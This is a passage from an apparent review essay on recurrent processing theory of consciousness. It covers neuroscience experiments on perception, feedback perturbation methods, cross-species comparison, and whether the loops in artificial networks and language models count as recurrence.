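| 10 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.36, 0.36 |

Removing feedback leaves the higher area's first two values unchanged and weakens the later response, which is much what an experimenter testing RPT would hope to see. However, the last column shows that a response can last just as long without feedback. In a real brain, the lower area's persistence might come from lateral connections, which RPT counts as recurrent, or from slow processes inside single neurons, which it does not. The same problem arises in software agents, because an ordinary memory store can preserve a signal.

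Disturbing the higher area would distinguish the two long responses. If the experimenter adds 1 unit of activity there, the lower area gains 0.25 at the next step when feedback is intact and nothing when it is absent.

The model also shows why temporal generalisation differs from persistence. At the start, all the information is in the lower area, so a decoder trained then would rely on that area. Without feedback, most of the information that remains at step 10 is in the higher area. The original decoder would miss it, but one trained at step 10 could still detect it.

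Feedback makes this model less stable in two ways. Because the model is linear, a disturbance fades at the same rate as a response, so feedback that prolongs the response also slows recovery. It increases variability too. If independent random noise enters both areas at every step, the variance of the lower area's activity settles at 5.8 times the noise variance with feedback and 2.0 times without it. Recurrence can make trials more alike only if the network is nonlinear, so that it can draw different starting states towards the same pattern, called an attractor.

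### Comparing seen and unseen trials

Several studies have found that brain activity is more reproducible when people see a stimulus. Schurger, Pereira and colleagues (2010), in *Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations*, scanned 12 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while they viewed line drawings of faces and houses, each in two colours. The drawing was visible when both eyes received the same colours, but when the eyes received opposite colours, these fused and the drawing disappeared into a yellowish square.

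Participants identified visible drawings almost perfectly but scored only 54% on invisible ones, and their bets showed no sign that they knew when they were right. A decoder could still distinguish faces from houses using activity in the temporal lobes, with 63% accuracy for visible drawings and 58% for invisible ones. A decoder trained on visible drawings failed on invisible ones, and vice versa. The angle between responses to the same category varied less for visible drawings, although the responses were no stronger.

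This difference appeared only in the parts of the temporal lobes that best distinguished the invisible drawings. In the parts that best distinguished the visible ones, reproducibility was the same in both conditions. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence that what people see is represented more reproducibly. The researchers suggested that visible drawings might produce the "settled" states of recurrent networks, but they analysed the signal 4 seconds after the drawing appeared, far too late to separate recurrent activity from the feedforward sweep.

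In *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived* (2015), Schurger, Sarigiannidis and colleagues used faster recordings, combining EEG with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields outside the head. People viewed stimuli at the threshold of visibility. After a stimulus appeared, activity became less variable across trials, and then it became less variable across seen trials than across unseen ones. At about the same time, the pattern of activity within each seen trial also became steadier. This steadiness alone was enough to classify individual trials as seen or unseen.

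Another study by the same group seemed to find the opposite. According to Biyu He, the study's decoders for a stimulus's location worked over a wider range of times when people had not seen the stimulus, which suggests the pattern was steadier on unseen trials.

Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They recorded MEG from 11 people who judged the tilt of a faint striped patch lasting 33 to 67 ms. Participants reported seeing the patch on about half the trials, and on the rest they still guessed its tilt correctly 62% of the time. Below 5 cycles per second (Hz), the pattern of brain activity changed faster on seen trials, and its speed peaked about 400 ms after the patch appeared. Between 5 and 30 Hz, the pattern became steadier on seen trials. Whether seeing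 goes with stability therefore depends partly on which frequencies researchers analyze.

The slow activity was more informative about perception. A decoder using it distinguished seen from unseen trials with 80% accuracy at 700 ms, while decoders using the signal filtered to 5–30 Hz did no better than chance. From about 200 ms, each decoder worked only near its training time. After about a second, decoders began to work across a wide range of times, perhaps because participants were holding their answers in memory.

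Baria and colleagues also measured how widely trials were scattered by multiplying their standard deviations along five main patterns of activity. This "volume" fell by 48% on seen trials with correct answers and by 18% on unseen ones. Multiplying five numbers makes these changes look large. They are equivalent to each standard deviation falling by only about 12% on the seen trials and about 4% on the unseen ones.

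The researchers interpret the convergence as robustness, because trials that began in slightly different states came to follow a similar path. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring recovery, but it does not measure recovery itself, because the researchers used natural differences between trials and did not disturb the brain.

### Is lower variability a sign of recurrence?

The lower variability might come from recurrent networks settling into an attractor, but there are other possible explanations, such as weaker ongoing rhythms. *The Relationship between Trial-by-Trial Variability and Oscillations of Cortical Population Activity* found that falls in MEG variability were tightly coupled to weaker alpha and beta rhythms (roughly 8 to 30 Hz). Ongoing rhythms are at different points in their cycle on different trials, which makes the recordings differ. If a stimulus weakens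 the rhythms, the trials become more alike even if the response to the stimulus itself has not changed. This explanation is less convincing for Baria and colleagues' main result, which came from slower activity.

Some of the difference between seen and unseen trials was present before the stimulus. Baria and colleagues could predict whether a person would see the patch from activity a second before it appeared. The angles between trials were also more consistent on seen trials from 400 ms beforehand. These early differences cannot be recurrent processing of the patch, though they might affect how well such processing starts.

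Lepauvre (2025), in *Temporal Crossroads*, explains why comparisons of seen and unseen trials can mislead. Seeing may depend on earlier events, such as a shift of attention, and may lead to later ones, such as storing the stimulus in memory or preparing a report. These events also differ between seen and unseen trials, so we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference is the experience itself.

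### Information can last without awareness

Unseen stimuli can also leave lasting traces, so persistence does not by itself show that a stimulus was seen. In *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information* (King, Pescetelli and Dehaene, 2016), participants remembered the tilt of a masked striped patch, compared it with the tilt of a second patch 800 ms later, and rated the first patch's visibility from 0 (unseen) to 3 (clearly seen). They still compared the tilts correctly on 58% of the trials they rated 0.

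MEG decoders could detect the target's presence throughout the delay. Their score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen trial with a target above one without a target, so chance is 0.5.

| Visibility rating | Score at 100–250 ms | Score at 300–800 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Information about unseen targets declined more but did not disappear. The evidence that the brain retained their tilt is weaker. Ordinary decoding of the tilt was not significant during the delay (p = 0.10), and only an additional analysis found a slight bias towards the correct angle. People gave a rating of 0 on only about 7% of trials with a target, so the unseen condition had relatively few trials.

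Defenders of RPT could say that the unseen signal lasted because it kept moving forward through the visual hierarchy. The two-area model shows how this can happen. Without feedback, activity in the higher area peaks at step 3, when activity in the lower area has already fallen by two-thirds. A longer chain of areas would delay the peak further. King and colleagues raise this possibility, but they conclude that the higher stages of visual processing can briefly maintain unseen information. If local recurrence maintained that information, defenders of RPT would have to reply that the recurrence was too weak to produce consciousness or that the ratings were too cautious.

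### The Cogitate experiment

The studies above used faint or hidden stimuli. The Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration between supporters of rival theories and neutral researchers, instead asked what happens in the brain while people continue to see something clearly. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. Dehaene represented workspace theory, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. They agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

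The researchers recorded brain activity from 256 participants, using fMRI with 120, MEG with 102 and electrodes inside the skull with 34 patients. Participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Each category had 20 items, shown from the front, left and right. Participants watched for two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. The main analysis of duration used categories that were irrelevant to the task at the time, which reduced the influence of decisions and reports.

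IIT predicted that activity and information about the image would continue in the back of the cortex for as long as people saw it. Workspace theory predicted a short burst in prefrontal cortex about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appeared, and another after it disappeared. Between the bursts, the brain would keep the information without sustained firing.

The electrodes inside the skull provided the clearest test. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted about as long as the stimulus. Twelve of these, mostly over early visual areas, responded to every category. The other 13 preferred particular categories, mostly faces, and many were in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Only eight of the 53 face-selective electrodes recorded activity that lasted about as long as the stimulus, and most responded briefly when the face appeared.

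In prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded to the images, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis was able to detect this pattern, since it found it at 10 electrodes in visual areas. A more flexible exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both times, but the responses came after only 0.15 seconds.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
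| IIT | Activity and information in posterior cortex last as long as the stimulus | Passed the agreed criteria, but information about face orientation faded after 0.5 seconds |
| IIT | Fast (gamma) synchrony between V1/V2 and areas selective for faces or objects continues throughout | Failed. Synchrony was brief and confined to 2–25 Hz |
| Workspace | Prefrontal cortex responds when the stimulus appears and when it disappears | Failed at the disappearance |
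| Workspace | Prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas selective for faces or objects | Failed on the agreed measure, though an exploratory measure found a link at the predicted time |

The failure of workspace theory's offset prediction seems more certain than the failure of IIT's synchrony prediction, because the same electrodes had picked up strong responses when the images appeared. The exploratory connectivity analysis used to test synchrony had only 12 electrodes in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. The MEG data came from more people, but MEG measures of how information lasted supported neither theory.

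The experiment did not test RPT. Ferrante and colleagues say that some theories centred on the back of the brain, such as local recurrency theory, may share IIT's prediction about duration, but nobody had agreed on what result would count against RPT. The researchers also didn't disrupt activity in any part of the brain, and they showed clearly visible images with no unseen condition. Activity in visual cortex might have continued simply because the eyes were still sending signals. The sustained responses therefore show that visual cortex can track a continuing stimulus, but not that feedback sustains the activity or the experience.

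According to ARC-COGITATE's web page on the study (2025), the full dataset is openly available. Defenders of RPT could use it to predict which areas should exchange signals during a long presentation, and for how long, then test the prediction on new data.

### Does a lasting experience need lasting activity?

According to Dehaene's account of workspace theory, someone can see a face for 1.5 seconds without any activity representing the face lasting that long. On this account, a burst of activity updates the content of experience, which then remains the same until the next update, even if the neurons are silent in between.

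This possibility is worth taking seriously because a representation of how long something lasted need not last equally long, just as someone can write "the light was on for an hour" in a few seconds. But this argument works best for judgements people make afterwards. It is less clear whether it explains why the face seems to be there throughout. Workspace theory also lacks a confirmed signal for the end of the experience, because the response at the face's disappearance was missing.

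The fading of orientation information is a problem for the view that experience requires continuous activity. Participants presumably continued to see which way a face was turned, yet the analysis could not decode this from the electrode recordings after half a second. The information may have persisted in a few neurons that the electrodes missed, or in a form the analysis could not detect, so the failure to decode it is weak evidence that it was absent from the brain. Proponents of the view still need to find the activity that carries this detail.

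RPT does not yet specify how the duration of an experience relates to the duration of recurrent processing. If an experience consists in recurrent processing, the simplest reading is that it lasts only while the processing does. But if a recurrent exchange takes tens of milliseconds, proponents of RPT must also explain whether experience stops between exchanges or whether each exchange produces an experience that extends over some interval.

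To test these ideas, researchers could show a face for 1.5 seconds, deliver a magnetic pulse to visual cortex after 1 second, and ask people whether the face briefly faded. On the simplest reading of RPT, interrupting recurrence for long enough should interrupt the experience. If the brain stores the content silently, the face should seem to continue unless the pulse triggers an update. The researchers would need the usual controls for the pulse's click and any phosphene it causes. They could also use EEG to measure how long the information about the face takes to recover.

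### When activity is too stable

Even if some stability helps perception, more is not necessarily better. The synchronous firing of a generalised seizure and the slow waves of dreamless sleep can both last a long time and repeat with little variation, so they could score high on persistence or reproducibility even though the person is unconscious.

In the two-area model, raising feedback from 0.25 to 0.36 raises the largest eigenvalue to 1, so part of the response never fades. The response to each new stimulus then adds to what remains of all the earlier responses, and the areas register the current stimulus less well. With any more feedback, activity grows without limit. Real neurons cannot fire infinitely fast, so the model does not describe seizures, but it shows that stronger recurrence can make a system less responsive to the world.

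Evidence from patients also suggests that longer-lasting patterns can accompany reduced consciousness. EEG microstates are short periods when the pattern of voltages across the scalp stays roughly the same. *Effect of topographic comparison of electroencephalographic microstates on the diagnosis and prognosis* reports that these periods tended to lengthen as patients' level of consciousness declined. However, microstates lasted about as long in minimally conscious patients as in vegetative patients. A classifier using the duration and frequency of microstates correctly identified only 63% of vegetative patients, with a specificity of 75%.

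Schurger and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Their stability measure also separated patients by level of consciousness, but they associate greater stability with conscious perception. The two results can both be right, because Schurger and colleagues measured how activity behaved after a sound, whereas microstates describe how long patterns last in the ongoing EEG. A brain might need to hold a pattern briefly in response to a stimulus and then be able to leave it. An increase in stability could therefore be as abnormal as a decrease, so a prediction that disrupting feedback will reduce stability should specify the frequency band, the period after the stimulus and the range of values expected during ordinary seeing.

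## Comparing results between tasks, individuals and species

Ordinary values for stability and the other measures depend on what the subject is doing and differ between individuals and species, as do the effects of a perturbation. The same light or magnetic pulse can abolish one ability and spare another, or affect one animal more than another, even if experience depends on feedback in the same way in all of them.

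### Some tasks need more feedback than others

The brain could in principle detect a bright spot on a plain screen from the first spikes in V1. To find a patch of tilted lines among other lines, it has to compare separate parts of the image, which probably takes longer and involves more feedback. To judge confidence, it also has to estimate how reliable its first answer was. A perturbation could therefore stop a subject from finding the patch or judging confidence while the subject still saw the display. This may have happened to the mice that could no longer find texture figures.

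How long a task depends on a brain structure also varies outside the cortex. In *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice*, researchers suppressed activity in the colliculus at various delays while eight mice reported which side a figure was on. Later suppression impaired accuracy less. Accuracy had recovered halfway when suppression began at 99 ms for contrast figures, 156 ms for figures that differed in orientation, and 134 ms for figures whose stripes were only shifted. The last two estimates are uncertain by 30 ms or more, so the evidence for a difference is modest. If the difference is real, a long period of vulnerability to suppression is not by itself evidence of feedback within visual cortex.

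### One delay, two stages of processing

A mouse can need V1 for longer even when the visual stimulus stays the same. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex*, Oude Lohuis, Pie and colleagues (2022) continuously showed mice moving stripes and played them a sound, occasionally changing the stripes' orientation or the sound's pitch. Four mice earned rewards only for reporting visual changes. Another 17 had to report both kinds of change, licking one spout for vision and another for sound. Both groups detected visual changes about equally well, but the second group took longer to respond.

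The researchers silenced V1 by activating its inhibitory neurons, starting either when the stripes changed or 200 ms later, and kept it silent until the mouse made a choice. They also recorded when V1 activity began to differ between changes the mice reported and changes they missed. The table lists when this difference, labelled "choice signal", began for changes near each mouse's detection threshold.

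| | Vision only | Vision and hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice signal begins in V1 | 162 ms | 288 ms |
| V1 silenced from the change onwards | Detection impaired | Detection impaired |
| V1 silenced from 200 ms | No significant impairment | Detection impaired |

The choice signal began about 40 ms before 200 ms in the first group and almost 90 ms after it in the second. Calling everything after 200 ms "late" would therefore apply the same label to two different stages of the decision.

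Reaction times varied within the groups as well. Silencing from 200 ms spared performance in sessions with fast reactions, including some from the multisensory group. It reduced performance in slow sessions, including one from the vision-only group, and abolished detection in the slowest. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.42), so reaction time left most of the variation unexplained.

The groups also differed in the kind of choice they made, because the vision-only mice were rewarded at only one spout. A second experiment removed this difference by having both groups lick left or right to report the side of a visual stimulus. The multisensory group also reported touches to their whiskers. Silencing V1 in one hemisphere from 240 ms again impaired the detection of faint visual stimuli only in the multisensory group. It did not impair the detection of touches, or of visual stimuli on the side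 that the other hemisphere represents, so the light used for silencing had not disrupted behaviour in general.

These results count against using a fixed time after the stimulus as the boundary between unconscious and conscious processing, but they are much weaker evidence about RPT. Local recurrence begins well before 200 ms, so the vision-only mice may have seen the change before the light came on. The slower mice may have seen it too, but needed V1 for longer to settle on a response. V1 carried similar information about the stripes' orientation in both groups, which suggests that the slower mice needed the extra time to use the information, not to extract it. Oude Lohuis and colleagues leave open whether other areas drew on V1's output for longer or exchanged signals with it. As in other experiments with delayed silencing, the light also blocked continuing input from the eye.

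### Taking the report away

According to *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, seen trials also involve more memory and reporting than unseen ones in masking, the attentional blink and other common designs. No-report designs are meant to avoid this problem. In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, people viewed images so faint that they saw only about half of the faces shown. They had to report on faces in some screen positions but not in others. The researchers then used pupil size and eye movements to classify the unreported faces as seen or unseen.

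This method assumes that seeing a face affects the eyes in the same way whether or not the person has to report it. It also uses the reported trials to define seeing, so, like the validation of PCI, it cannot test Lamme's claim that people have experiences they are unable to report.

Other no-report designs use binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and people see the two alternate. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes the hope that researchers could compare sessions with and without reports to identify the activity due to reporting, then subtract it. The subtraction works only if reporting adds activity without changing the rest. People may also keep noticing and judging what they see when nobody asks them to report it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, notes that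 no-report designs don't remove these private judgements.

No-report designs may also leave out too much. If someone sees an unfamiliar vehicle and then hears its name, the name may change how they experience what they saw. In *The No-Report Paradigm*, this example raises the question of whether researchers should exclude such later interpretation from the experience.

A compromise is to delay the report. In *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*, people viewed a striped patch, and the fixation point changed colour 650 ms after the patch appeared. The new colour determined which eye movement meant "seen" and which meant "unseen", so people could not prepare the movement until then. They still had to remember whether they had seen the patch, so the delay separates experience from movement better than from memory.

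*Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* argues that doubts about subjects' reports are most reasonable in cases of masking, inattention and brain damage, and less so for ordinary judgements under normal viewing conditions. Tests of RPT depend heavily on the first group of cases.

Researchers sometimes have to assume what an animal is experiencing. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to record from macaques and mice during clear, long-lasting stimuli that the animals do not have to report. They assume that the animals consciously perceive these stimuli because nothing else competes with them. This is plausible, but a perturbation might change the experience in a way the experimenters could not detect. The protocol includes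 some brief, masked images as a check on awareness, but only for the macaques.

### Confidence and wagers

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in an answer, or have them bet on it. Someone who is only guessing should bet no more on correct answers than on wrong ones. But people differ in how well they judge their own performance, and easier tasks make this judgement easier. *Segregated Co-activation Patterns in the Emergence of Decision Confidence During Visual Perception* recommends measuring metacognitive efficiency, which corrects for the effect of task difficulty. Researchers often calculate it as meta-d′ divided by d′, where meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal judge would produce ratings as informative as the person's.

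In blindsight, efficiency can be close to zero. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reports that a patient known as GY sometimes expressed high confidence, but the ratings were a poor guide to which answers were correct. The researchers also simulated damage to V1 by reducing activity in the first layer of a neural network to 1% of normal. The network still discriminated well, but its confidence no longer predicted its accuracy. Because the simulation weakened the whole signal, the same pattern in a person or animal would not show that feedback in particular had failed.

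Confidence also depends on processes outside vision. Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, gave magnetic pulses to premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Pulses that affected the representation of the unchosen response made people less confident in their correct answers, but people discriminated the images as well as before. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation-Induced Motor Cortex Activity Influences Visual Awareness Judgments* reports that people gave higher awareness ratings after an extra movement that was congruent with the way they answered the main task. If a pulse to V1 lowered confidence and spared accuracy, that alone would not show that awareness had gone, because confidence can fall for other reasons.

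Ratings and bets also reflect how cautious people are. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection*, Peters, Fesi and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by asking 14 people to compare two stimuli instead of rating one. On each trial, a small tilted bar could appear in each of two intervals. In one interval, a pulse to visual cortex came 100, 114 or 128 ms after the bar. People judged the tilt in both intervals, then chose the one in which the bar was more visible.

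The pulses lowered accuracy but did not produce blindsight. With blindsight, people would have been able to identify a bar's tilt while finding the bar no more visible than a blank interval, but they tended to choose the bar as more visible. Even when both intervals were blank, they chose the one with the pulse 61% of the time. Peters and colleagues propose that the pulse adds noise to the visual signal and that people mistake strong noise for a clear stimulus because the brain does not allow for the extra noise. A model based on this idea fitted the choices better than one in which the brain did allow for it. However, a faint phosphene could also have led people to choose the pulse when both intervals were blank.

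The trials most relevant to RPT are those with a bar in both intervals. At equal accuracy, people chose the bar with the pulse an estimated 51.7% of the time, so the two bars looked about equally visible. If the pulses had mainly removed feedback, we would expect less than 50% under RPT. But noise or phosphenes may have made the bar with the pulse seem more visible and hidden a real loss.

An animal can also make a kind of bet, for instance by waiting longer for a reward it expects. Experimenters would have to check that a mouse that gives up early is not just less thirsty or less patient. Even a good bet shows only that the animal has information about its own accuracy, which would count as access under RPT.

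### Differences between individuals

Peters and colleagues set the pulse strength separately for each person. They flashed four-digit numbers and looked for the weakest pulse that stopped the person from reporting the last two digits on at least three of five trials. This threshold ranged from 45% to 77% of the stimulator's maximum output and averaged 65%. A fixed pulse at the average would have been much stronger than necessary for some people and too weak for others. Pulses that are too weak to hide a target can sometimes make it easier to detect, so a fixed strength might have opposite effects on two people.

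Individual calibration does not guarantee the same effect. In a control experiment by Peters and colleagues, 13 people went through the same calibration and task, but the coil holder did not adjust for small head movements. The pulses no longer significantly impaired performance.

A similar problem may lie behind a disagreement about prefrontal cortex. An earlier study reported that repeated pulses there made people worse at judging their own accuracy without affecting the accuracy itself. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to reproduce this effect, first with separate groups and then by testing the same people under different conditions, and found no impairment in either experiment. Neither team used each person's anatomy to guide the coil, so they may have stimulated different areas. Alternatively,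 the original result may have been a false positive.

Researchers also have to choose what to calibrate the pulse strength against. Allen and colleagues used phosphenes, which reflect how easily the pulse excites visual cortex. Peters and colleagues used the loss of a visible target, which is closer to the effect they wanted. But if researchers choose a pulse because it prevents report, they can't treat the loss of report as a discovery. The informative result is how that pulse strength affects discrimination. Neither threshold measures how much feedback the pulse disrupts.

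Pulse timing also needs to be calibrated for each person. If the signal from an image reaches one person's V1 at 55 ms and another's at 70 ms, a pulse at 100 ms comes 45 ms after the signal in the first person and 30 ms after it in the second. Averaging across people can then hide individual patterns. If everyone has two short periods of vulnerability, but their timing varies slightly from person to person, the group may appear to have a single long one.

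Results also depend on which subjects remain in the experiment. Allen and colleagues lost volunteers who saw no phosphenes, and Oude Lohuis and colleagues excluded mice that failed to learn the multisensory task within two months. The remaining multisensory mice had therefore passed a test that the vision-only mice never faced, which might account for some of the difference between the groups. The researchers did adjust the stimuli to each animal, which was important because the smallest change in orientation that mice could reliably detect ranged from 4 to 12 degrees.

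### Differences between species

Gibbons and colleagues have designed matching experiments for macaques and mice, but the two versions still differ in many ways.

| | Macaques | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Faces and objects | Striped patterns and tones |
| Sensory areas recorded | Inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area | Primary visual and auditory cortex |
| Period in which ignition should occur | 250–500 ms | 150–400 ms |
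| Disruption of prefrontal cortex | Electrical stimulation | Silencing with light |
| Workspace theory's prediction for information in parietal cortex | It changes in either direction | It decreases |

The researchers chose an earlier period for mice because signals generally reach cortical areas sooner in their smaller brains, and they plan to test whether the information does appear earlier. They also allow for either direction of change in macaques because they are less sure that electrical stimulation will suppress activity. These adjustments are sensible, but if the results differ between species, the cause could be the stimuli, the areas or the type of disruption as easily as the species. Pilot recordings to check the effect of the silencing will help only with the type of disruption.

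The layout of the cortex limits what experimenters can disrupt. They can silence most of a mouse's V1 with light from above, whereas magnetic pulses aimed at human V1 may mainly disrupt V2 and V3.

Species may also differ in how much they can do without V1. In their second experiment, Oude Lohuis and colleagues silenced V1 from the start, and mice could still locate high-contrast stimuli. The researchers suggest that the superior colliculus was enough for this, although some of V1 may have remained active. The colliculus may play a larger part in a mouse's ordinary vision than in ours, so we cannot infer from blindsight in people that the mice saw nothing.

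A difference caused by anaesthesia can look like a difference between species. If feedback had a stronger effect in Vasile and colleagues' mice than in Nurminen and colleagues' marmosets, the reason might be that the mice were awake and the marmosets were anaesthetised. Testing the same animals in both states would show how much of the difference is due to anaesthesia.

### A procedure for comparison

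Researchers who want to compare the effects of losing feedback between tasks, individuals or species could take these steps:

1. **Match the effect on feedback, not the dose.** In animals, record from V1 and adjust the light until it reduces the influence of the higher area by the same proportion in each subject. Two animals may need very different amounts of light. In people, use the best available EEG marker of feedback and acknowledge that it is indirect.
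2. **Set the delay by events in the brain and behaviour.** Measure when V1 first responds and how quickly the subject usually reacts on undisturbed trials. To silence V1 about 40 ms after the choice signal begins, Oude Lohuis and colleagues would have had to start at about 200 ms in the vision-only mice and 330 ms in the multisensory ones.
3. **Include a task that needs little feedback.** Make it as difficult as the main task before the perturbation. If accuracy then falls from 85% to 70% at finding texture figures and from 85% to 82% at detecting a faint spot, 12 of the 15 percentage points lost are specific to the first task. Measure awareness separately in both, since even a specific loss may be a loss of ability alone.
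4. **Report results for each individual.** Show how performance changes with the strength and timing of the perturbation in every subject, and say who dropped out and why. An average loss of 10 points could mean that everyone lost 10, or that one subject in five lost 50 and the others lost nothing.
5. **Validate every threshold in the population where it will be used.** A PCI cut-off based on human EEG does not carry over to mice, and a pupil response that indicates seeing in healthy adults may not do so in patients. Where nobody can obtain reports to check a threshold against, use it to compare conditions within the same subjects, not to decide which of them are conscious.

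## Removing recurrence from artificial networks

Researchers can remove feedback completely from an artificial neural network, whereas in animals they never know exactly how much remains. The network consists of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Setting a weight to zero, which is called ablation, deletes that connection and nothing else. Ablation avoids the problems of silencing feedback with light in animals, where some signal can leak through and the light can spread to neighbouring areas or warm the tissue.

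Researchers can also repeat a trial exactly. A program's random seed is the number that fixes all its chance events. If the intact and ablated networks run from the same seed, they begin in the same state and receive the same input and noise, so any difference between them must come from the ablation. Researchers can also record every unit at every step, whereas Nurminen and colleagues recorded from a marmoset's V1 with 24 electrode contacts.

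Ablation results can still be misleading, because a network trained with feedback adjusts its other weights to the feedback signals. After the cut, it may fail at a task that a network without feedback could have learned. Ablation therefore shows what the trained network relies on, but to find out what the task requires, researchers have to train a second network without the connection, preferably with the same number of adjustable weights. Neither experiment measures awareness, because there is no agreed way to tell whether an artificial network has any experience.

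### What the recurrence indicators require

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, propose judging AI systems by features that they derive from scientific theories of consciousness. They call these features indicators. An indicator can raise or lower our confidence that a system is conscious, but none is decisive. Two of them come from RPT:

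- **RPT-1** requires input modules, the parts of a system that process incoming information, to use algorithmic recurrence.
- **RPT-2** requires input modules to generate organised, integrated perceptual representations, such as a scene in which figures stand out from the background and objects have positions relative to one another.

RPT-1 specifies algorithmic recurrence, in which an operation is repeated but no physical component has to be used twice. In a brain, a neuron's output can travel round a loop and affect the same neuron again. Butlin and colleagues call this implementational recurrence, because one physical component processes the information repeatedly. A program can get the same result by passing information through a series of layers with the same weights, so that each layer repeats the same operation. Butlin and colleagues chose algorithmic recurrence for their indicator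 because standard AI simulates its networks and does not give each unit its own piece of hardware.

Lamme told Butlin and colleagues that RPT can take this weaker reading. He also suggested a biological reading, in which recurrence matters because it engages particular neurotransmitters and receptors that help synapses change. Butlin and colleagues set the biological reading aside because it would rule out consciousness in any artificial system from the start.

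Many existing AI systems meet RPT-1, and Butlin and colleagues think it may be necessary for consciousness without, by itself, making it much more likely. They also include RPT-1 for a reason that does not depend on RPT, which is that a system cannot represent change or continuity unless information about the past affects what it does now.

A system can meet either indicator without the other. A program that keeps a running average of the temperature meets RPT-1 because it uses algorithmic recurrence, but it doesn't represent the organised scene that RPT-2 requires. The feedforward model of figure-ground responses described earlier partly meets RPT-2 without any recurrence.

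### Does a language model's loop count?

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most such models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information once through a stack of layers, from first to last. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the stack again.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that older designs that carry an internal state from step to step have algorithmic recurrence in a limited sense, but that a transformer's forward pass does not. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also counts the repeated runs, but calls them "a very shallow form of iteration" because the layers do not constrain one another at the same time. Shiller and colleagues describe a minimal reading of RPT on which any structured feedback over incoming or internally generated data might count. A language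 model could plausibly meet that standard.

These sources agree on most of the engineering but differ on whether to assess a single forward pass or the whole process of writing a reply, and on how much feedback is enough.

The return route is narrow, because the last layers of a standard transformer can influence the first ones only through the token just produced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, whereas the model's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers per token. Later passes can also use stored activity from earlier ones. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes work by Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in which editing this stored activity changed a model's answers about what it was. But each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so the stored information still moves up the stack.

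Feedback changes how a V1 neuron responds to the same patch of texture, but when a standard language model reads its own output, its stored representation of the user's earlier words stays the same, because later positions in the text cannot affect earlier ones. A language model writing a long reply is therefore recurrent in the literal sense that later processing stages influence earlier ones, but it lacks the part that interested Lamme, which is the revision of the first analysis of the input. It seems a poor match for RPT-1, which requires recurrence within the input modules.

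Other findings show that a high score for integration, or even something resembling ignition, does not prove that a network has feedback. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Urbina-Rodriguez et al., 2026) reports that in the middle layers of several families of language model, the parts jointly carry information that they do not carry separately. This pattern was absent before training, and ablating the components responsible harmed performance disproportionately. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a small set of representations that many later layers read, with limited capacity and an abrupt, all-or-none response to ambiguous input. They compare it to a global workspace, although other researchers prefer the more cautious label "working memory". All of this happens within a single forward pass, in which processing unfolds across successive layers as it would over time in a brain.

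### A small agent with a removable loop

In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) removed a loop from a system simple enough to describe in a few equations. "ReCoN" stands for Request Confirmation Network, a kind of program that runs scripts for sensing and acting. "Ipsundrum" is Nicholas Humphrey's word for a self-sustaining loop that, in his theory, prolongs and thickens sensation.

Sanyal's agents, which do not learn, move through simple corridors and grids. At each step, the software combines touch, smell and vision into one number, the input. The baseline agent lacks the loop, a second variant has it, and a third adds a crude stand-in for emotion, which tracks how good or bad the agent's state is and how aroused the agent is.

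Slightly simplified, the loop works like this:

N = input + p × (previous E) + 0.5

X = d × (previous X) + (1 − d) × N

E = g × h × X

N is the sensory signal, X is a running average of it, and E is the feedback that returns to N at the next step. The software keeps N and E between 0 and 1. The number d is the share of the running average that survives each step, which Sanyal calls integration, and g, h and p set the strength of the feedback. Putting the first and third equations into the second shows what fraction of X remains from one step to the next once the input has gone:

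α = d + (1 − d) × (g × h × p)

This is exact only while no value hits its limits and the signal responds in proportion to its input. Suppose d is 0.8 and the loop gain, g × h × p, is 0.9 (these are not Sanyal's settings).

| Feedback | Integration | α | Time for the trace in X to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 | 34 steps |
| Off | On | 0.8 | 3 steps |
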